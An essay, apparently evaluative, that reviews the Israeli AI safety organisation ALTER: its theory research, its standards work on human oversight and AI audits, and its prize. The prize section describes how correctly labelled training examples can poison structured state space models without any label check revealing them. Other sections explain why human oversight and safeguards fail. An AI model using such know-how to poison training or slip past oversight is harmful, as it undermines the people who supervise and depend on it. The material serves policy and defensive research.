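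The first part of her reply is stronger than the second. A delay is worth more if someone uses it to solve the problem, whatever the timeline. But several decades seems like a long estimate when a commercial model can improve one of her theorems. This also helps her case a little, since theory may now progress faster than it did when MIRI gave up on it.

Another complaint is that Kosoy does not explain why her work is necessary. Under the LessWrong announcement of *Ambiguous Online Learning*, a sympathetic reader wrote that this is partly why few people do this kind of work. Kosoy replied by pointing to her agenda and calling the paper her "first rigorous foray into compositional learning theory", which studies how learners can exploit the fact that the world is made of reusable parts. Her answer makes sense to someone who has already read the agenda, which is long.

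### Finding people to do the work

Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing research programme does not help much. Kosoy thought her agenda was an exception because it had many "shovel-ready" problems that people could work on in parallel. ALTER's recruitment gave her a chance to show this, but it started badly.

The first attempt was an advertisement for a remote job open to candidates almost anywhere. In *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, Kosoy offered $60,000 to $180,000 a year. Applicants needed a record of proving original theorems, and the person hired would have to get results "with minimal or no guidance". When a commenter suggested advertising on academic job sites, Kosoy said she planned to advertise more widely later but did not understand the academic job market.

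ALTER (2023) reported that this first hire was "not as successful as hoped". It said that Kosoy would give more guidance in future and would hire people only once she understood what they planned to work on. ALTER also considered a research manager critical but had no money for one. The problems may have been ready to work on, but the work apparently required a good deal of Kosoy's time.

Meanwhile, ALTER offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda, open from September 2022 until October 2023. Entries had to contain a difficult new theorem or an unexpected new definition with useful properties. Four judges would each score the finalists from 0 to 4, and the winner needed at least 12 of the 16 points. Kosoy organised the prize mainly to find people to hire, and she again saw an advantage in identifying researchers who needed little guidance. ALTER received one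 submission, which it judged insufficient, so it did not award the prize or find anyone to hire.

More people showed interest when they did not have to prove a theorem first. In late 2023 ALTER collected "well over 100 responses" from people interested in mathematical alignment and began to introduce them to each other. This is weak evidence of how many could have worked on Kosoy's agenda, because mathematical alignment is a much wider field and filling in a form takes only a few minutes.

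Mentoring seems to have worked better than open competition. Kosoy taught participants in MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and by late 2023 one member of her first group was working on the agenda in a long-term position, according to *Agent Foundations track in MATS*. The American project that became CORAL took time to produce results, and in May 2024 ALTER reported "promising directions but no additional concrete outputs". Szűcs, who left in 2025, had tentatively planned to study regret bounds using decision-estimation coefficients, and Appel and Kosoy published on that subject a year later.

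*Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, February 2025) proposed a paid summer programme for two to four people, with weekly calls and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Interest was modest, and Kosoy called off the programme for lack of funding. Her later appeal for money to hire a third researcher also failed.

Vinayak Pathak had asked in the comments which projects the summer programme would offer. By October 2026 he was Kosoy's co-author and gave CORAL as his affiliation.

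Nobody who came through ALTER's 2022 job advert or its prize helped write any of the four main papers. Kosoy and Appel were already working together before ALTER existed. ALTER's clearest contribution to the research was employing Kosoy, which gave her time to work but did little to add researchers to the group.

Kosoy's closest academic tie in Israel is to the Technion in Haifa, where she is a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group. Her LessWrong profile describes her doctoral research and her work for CORAL and ALTER as "one and the same", so alignment funders pay for the research she does under the Technion's supervision. Moran helped develop the theory of partial concept classes, in which a hypothesis can leave some cases undefined, and Kosoy used a tool from that theory to prove one of her bounds on ambiguous learning.

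## ALTER's policy work and its community building in Israel

By 2026 most of ALTER's own work was on AI policy, especially technical standards, which are expert agreements on how organisations should do something. In 2024 ALTER joined the AI safety consortium run by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Later that year Manheim began helping to write a standard on human oversight for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). He also contributed as an individual expert to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, arguing for external auditors.

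### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO standards are voluntary, but laws often require organisations to follow "best practice" without defining it, and ALTER points out that a published standard then sets the minimum.

Suppose the law requires human oversight of an AI system that decides whose scans a hospital's doctor reads first. If the standard for oversight requires a doctor with the time and information to overrule the system, a hospital that provided neither will struggle to defend itself after an accident. If the standard only requires a doctor to be present, the same hospital can cite it as a defence, so a weak standard could be worse than none.

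Standards also gain force when buyers write them into contracts or regulators adopt them. In *Role of standards*, the NTIA, an American government agency, recommends involving outside experts as voluntary guidance starts to gain "binding force".

ALTER thinks ISO's work is especially important for the EU's AI Act, because it expects ISO standards to define terms such as "human oversight". The link is less direct than that because, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) explains, the European Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the Act's standards. Their own draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains requirements as well as guidance. The ISO text could still influence the European one, but mainly if the European committees borrow from it.

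ISO/IEC started work on the human oversight standard, 42105, in August 2023, more than a year before Manheim joined. A full draft went out for comment and a vote in November 2025, and by mid-2026 it had reached the final draft stage. ALTER had said this stage would be needed only if the draft required technical changes, so the text presumably changed after the vote. ALTER had wanted small wording changes to make the oversight requirements clearer, but has not said whether it got them. Publication was planned for late 2026, although the extra stage could delay it.

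Manheim has also contributed to an ISO document on the risks of generative AI, where ALTER wanted the list of risks to include loss of control and bioterrorism. ALTER wanted another document, on reliability, to be clear about what testing cannot show.

### The proposed audit standards board

ALTER's most ambitious policy idea is an independent board to write the rules for auditing AI and keep them up to date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) begin *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* with how fast AI systems change. ChatGPT gained new underlying models and the ability to handle images within about a year, so a safety test written for its launch would soon have been inadequate. A model can also become more dangerous without changing. One that writes code may pose no biological risk until someone releases better software for designing organisms.

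Someone therefore has to keep revising the tests. Companies could do it quickly, but outsiders would have little reason to trust them. Governments are slower, and developers tend to treat any fixed limit they set as a target. If a law caps a model's score on some measure of risk, and safety costs money, developers will be tempted to stop reducing the risk once the score is just below the cap.

Manheim and colleagues propose a standing board that is separate from government but includes regulators, companies, auditors and the public. One of their models is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance for American accountants as new questions arise. The comparison is slightly inexact, because that board writes rules for companies' accounts, while other bodies write the rules for auditors.

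Auditors following the AI board's standards would examine the finished model, how the company collected its data and trained the model, how it handled internal warnings, and whether employees thought it took safety seriously. They would also report serious failures that the company had already fixed. Otherwise a company could use the audit as free testing and quietly fix whatever the auditors found, and nobody else would learn from the mistakes.

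The proposal is less clear about what should happen when a model does badly. In one passage, Manheim and colleagues want audits to establish facts and leave the requirements to regulators and lawmakers. In another, they want standards bodies to set tests that models must pass, with development or release halted if they fail. Companies would presumably resist the second arrangement much more strongly, and the board needs their support. The paper also leaves the board's funding and governance to a future coalition, and in mid-2025 ALTER was still asking for ideas about who might host the board.

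### Why a person in the loop is not enough

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) addresses the narrower problem that laws and standards require human oversight without defining it. Aidan Homewood works at the Centre for the Governance of AI in London.

They define control as operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs, such as built-in limits or a person who approves each action. Oversight means either management and governance or a review of what has already happened. Oversight can help prevent harm, for instance when experts try to break a system before its release, but this depends on control, because someone must be able to act on what the experts find.

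A person added to an automated process can correct its mistakes only if they can notice and understand them and intervene in time, and if the organisation lets them overrule the machine. A car's fuel injection works too fast for a person to intervene, so engineers build in limits beforehand. Code written by a language model is hard to check because even a system's own developers often cannot tell what a change will do. Boredom and constant false alarms can also make someone less attentive, even if they are capable of spotting an error.

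A safeguard can also stop working when people use the system differently. For example, a self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, which won't work if the passengers are all children.

Manheim and Homewood want developers to document each safeguard: the risks it addresses, when it operates, what people do, the conditions it needs, how it could fail and when someone will review it. They also suggest a simple measure:

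Effectiveness = coverage × detection × remediation

If a company's safeguards covered 90% of the risks, detected 80% of the resulting failures and remedied 70% of those, the score would be only about 50%.

They also propose five levels of maturity. At the lowest, a company uses safeguards without defining the risks, which they call "safety-washing". At the highest, it publishes the risks and safeguards before using the system, even internally, and keeps monitoring for new risks. They adapted the scale from one by Microsoft, although Manheim's audit paper had described Microsoft's scale as an attempt to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Their version does require public documentation. They do not test whether two auditors would put the same company at the same level.

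Much of the argument is old, and they cite 1983 research on the "ironies of automation". The main contribution is a vocabulary that standards committees can use. In a discussion of his LessWrong post *No, we're not getting meaningful oversight of AI*, Manheim said he hoped better standards would make it harder for developers to claim oversight that was absent or impossible. The ISO draft has not fully adopted the vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) gives its scope as "human control and monitoring of AI systems" and calls all of this human oversight.

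Manheim and Homewood doubt that either control or oversight will be enough for the most advanced systems. Developers cannot design safeguards against risks that nobody has thought of, and some systems may be impossible to supervise meaningfully.

### Evaluation and biological risk

Manheim also spent much of his time on Evals-Consensus, a project to establish what specialists agree on about testing AI systems. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the project as "functionally a pre-registered protocol", meaning the organisers set out their method in advance. The Delphi rounds were complete by mid-2026, and the team was writing up the results.

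Other people manage the coalition and lead the literature review, while Manheim mostly helps with methods, contacts and fundraising. The project also competes with an official list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing, which an international network produced and NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. A separate survey of experts could still be useful if it reveals disagreements that the official list omits or understates.

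Manheim wrote a report for RAND on how AI might affect pathogen design. He presented it in December 2025 at a side event during a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. ALTER had said it could not disclose details of the planned projects, so the rest of the collaboration is hard to judge.

### How much influence ALTER has had

ALTER's boldest claim is that it may have helped inspire a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to create a standards body for the most advanced AI models. The heads of Microsoft, Block and Box endorsed his proposal, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). ALTER reported that language models "estimated a 40% probability" that its audit paper had substantively informed the proposal, directly or indirectly.

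This is very weak evidence. A language model has no record of what Hassabis and his advisers read. ALTER did not say which models it asked or how it worded the question, and "indirectly" could mean a slight influence that passed through several other people.

The two proposals also differ considerably. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers under government supervision. The organisation would test models up to 30 days before release, working with federal agencies and national laboratories. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but later a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

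ALTER's proposed board would mainly set standards for auditors, and it would be international and separate from government. Both plans call for independent experts and frequent updates, but most sensible proposals would too. Hassabis's essay does not mention ALTER's paper or include the paper's more distinctive ideas, such as reporting failures that a company has already fixed.

He could have found the general idea in many other places. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) took financial auditing's independent standards board as a model three months before Manheim and colleagues (2024) posted the first version of their paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposed an AI equivalent of the American board that oversees financial auditors. According to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), AI executives had already offered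 the G7 governments a common framework for setting standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also cited older regulators as models.

Direct influence therefore seems unlikely, and 40% looks much too high. ALTER's paper may have helped a little to make the idea familiar.

The ISO work is a more believable route to influence because Manheim takes part as an author. But many people write an ISO standard, and ALTER has not identified any wording that is there because of him. The NIST consortium is even harder to assess because its rules mostly stop members from sharing the work with outsiders. ALTER has acknowledged that the ISO standard will not lead directly to binding rules, and that AI risks may be growing faster than the committee can work.

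### The 2022 conference and what followed

ALTER's first big event in Israel was a two-day conference in October 2022, organised by Manheim and Erez Firt, a philosopher who directed a joint AI centre of the Technion and the University of Haifa. ALTER wanted to introduce AI safety to people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable, and then connect them with researchers abroad, rather than to present new safety research.

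The AI Safety Israel Conference's *Program* (2022) mixed alignment with more familiar academic subjects. At the Technion, Fazl Barez gave an introduction to alignment, Sarah Keren spoke about cooperation among AI agents, and Avi Rosenfeld discussed how to measure whether an AI system's decisions are explainable. Another session covered teaching software developers about fairness and ethics.

The next day, in Haifa, the speakers included Tomer Simon of Microsoft and the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known academics in AI safety, gave a talk and then joined a discussion with Yoav Shoham, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Kosoy was not listed as a speaker, although ALTER was already supporting her research.

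ALTER said the conference raised the profile of AI safety in Israel and helped it find possible collaborators, but it gave no figures. The clearest result was that ALTER met Ram Rachum there and made him its first AI safety fellow. He helped organise a conference in London on disobedience in AI and wrote several papers on how agents cooperate. The *Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* conference accepted one of the papers for 2024. At the end of the fellowship he was looking for money to continue.

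The other early fellow, Rona Tobolsky, worked mostly on biosecurity and iodine and began a master's degree in disaster management at Tel Aviv University. In 2024 Asher Brass, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, agreed to be a standards fellow alongside his existing job. The fellowships gave a few people useful support, but the programme was too small to build a research community.

Both the money and the supervision available limited the programme. ALTER wanted to avoid funding work that would do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. Manheim screened the proposals himself but found some hard to judge, so ALTER relied on informal advice from researchers at other organisations. This would have been easier in a city with more safety researchers.

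ALTER also helped start an introductory AI safety course in Israel and worked with EA Israel on weekly co-working days. ALTER considered the co-working days and a reading group successful, but they stopped when war broke out in late 2023. At the end of 2024, people were still only discussing whether to restart the co-working days. ALTER blamed the war and its own lack of money for the slow progress and said it could not afford to support promising researchers directly.

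### Working with the Israeli government

ALTER had limited success with Israeli lawmakers on AI. It met some of the main people involved at meetings of the Science and Technology Committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, but expected little from Israeli regulation.

ALTER got further on other subjects. In biosecurity, it has encouraged Israel to join the Biological Weapons Convention, and Manheim helped with a paper on using genetic sequencing in hospitals to detect new pathogens. ALTER advised on how Israel's rules on dangerous biological research might deal with AI, but by mid-2026 the war had put much of that work on hold. ALTER's campaign to iodise salt aims to correct an iodine deficiency that ALTER estimates lowers the median Israeli child's IQ by 4 points. ALTER also valued the campaign for giving it access to lawmakers it would not otherwise have met. A bill reached the Knesset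 in December 2024, and a year later the Ministry of Health had committed to requiring iodine in table salt. By mid-2026 the regulation was still under government review and had not gone out for public comment.

### The Israeli AI Safety Research Prize

In 2025 ALTER and the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence (IAAI) set up an annual prize for safety research done in Israel. Unlike ALTER's earlier $50,000 theory prize, it covers AI safety in general and accepts existing papers. Sarah Keren, who had spoken at the 2022 conference, advised on the final review with Reuth Mirsky and Scott Aaronson.

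The first winner was *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024). Structured state space models process a sequence by repeatedly updating an internal state, and some developers use them as a more efficient alternative to transformers, the usual design for language models. The paper proved that adding certain correctly labelled examples to the training data can ruin what such a model learns.

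They studied a large "student" model learning from the outputs of a small "teacher". The student could fit its training data in many ways, but training often leads it to a simple solution that also works on longer sequences. The reason lies in how training changes each number, *a*, on the diagonal of the matrix that updates the student's state. Leaving out a factor that differs from one number to another, the rate of change is:

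da/dt = g₀ + g₁a + g₂a² + …

The coefficients g₀, g₁ and so on depend on the training sequences and the student's current errors. All the *a*'s start near zero. If g₀ is also close to zero, they grow slowly until one passes a threshold and starts growing quickly, which leaves the student with a simple solution like the teacher's. Sequences with large values near the end can make g₀ large, which pushes all the *a*'s up from the start. The student may then fit its training data but fail on longer sequences.

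The proof of failure covers a deliberately simple case, but Slutzky and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments, including with a neural network trained on real images. The weakness is a security concern because the harmful examples have correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal an attack.

IAAI also lists two honourable mentions, one for a paper on biases hidden by language models' refusals to answer and the other for a paper on how well the models understand information security. None of the three belongs to Kosoy's agenda.

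Slutzky and colleagues posted their paper in October 2024, before the prize existed, so ALTER cannot take credit for the research. Three of the four were at Tel Aviv University and the fourth was at Princeton. Prizes usually reward work already done, and it will take a few more rounds to see whether this one changes what Israeli researchers choose to study. The deadline for the 2026 prize is 30 December.

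### Safety research that does not depend on ALTER

Israel has a good deal of other AI safety research, some of it much better funded. The European Research Council awarded Yisroel Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University €1.5 million over five years for a project on the safety of future human-level AI, according to the university's *Dr. Yisroel Mirsky awarded prestigious ERC grant to safeguard future AI systems*. That grant alone exceeds the roughly $1 million that ALTER had kept from all its known grants up to the end of 2023. Mirsky already ran a laboratory at the university on offensive uses of AI. Argaman Mordoch, a doctoral student at the same university, won IAAI's 2026 thesis award for work on learning models of an environment that are safe to use for planning.

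Companies in Israel also work on AI safety. CTech's *Mapping the leading Israeli talent shaping the next era of AI* names Irregular and Attestable as firms working with AI labs on safety and security, and mentions the strong local presence of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company. The article is by a partner at an Israeli venture capital firm, who has an interest in praising the local industry, but it shows that safety work in Israel has commercial backing. EA Israel has also run a programme on AI and cybersecurity with money from Open Philanthropy.

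ALTER is therefore more a small convenor of Israeli AI safety researchers than an organisation that employs most of them or sets their direction. It has unusually good links to international standards bodies and to people in the field who worry about human extinction. Rachum's fellowship is the best example of those links leading to new research. The prize could build more such links, since it brings ALTER into contact with university groups that already have their own staff and students.
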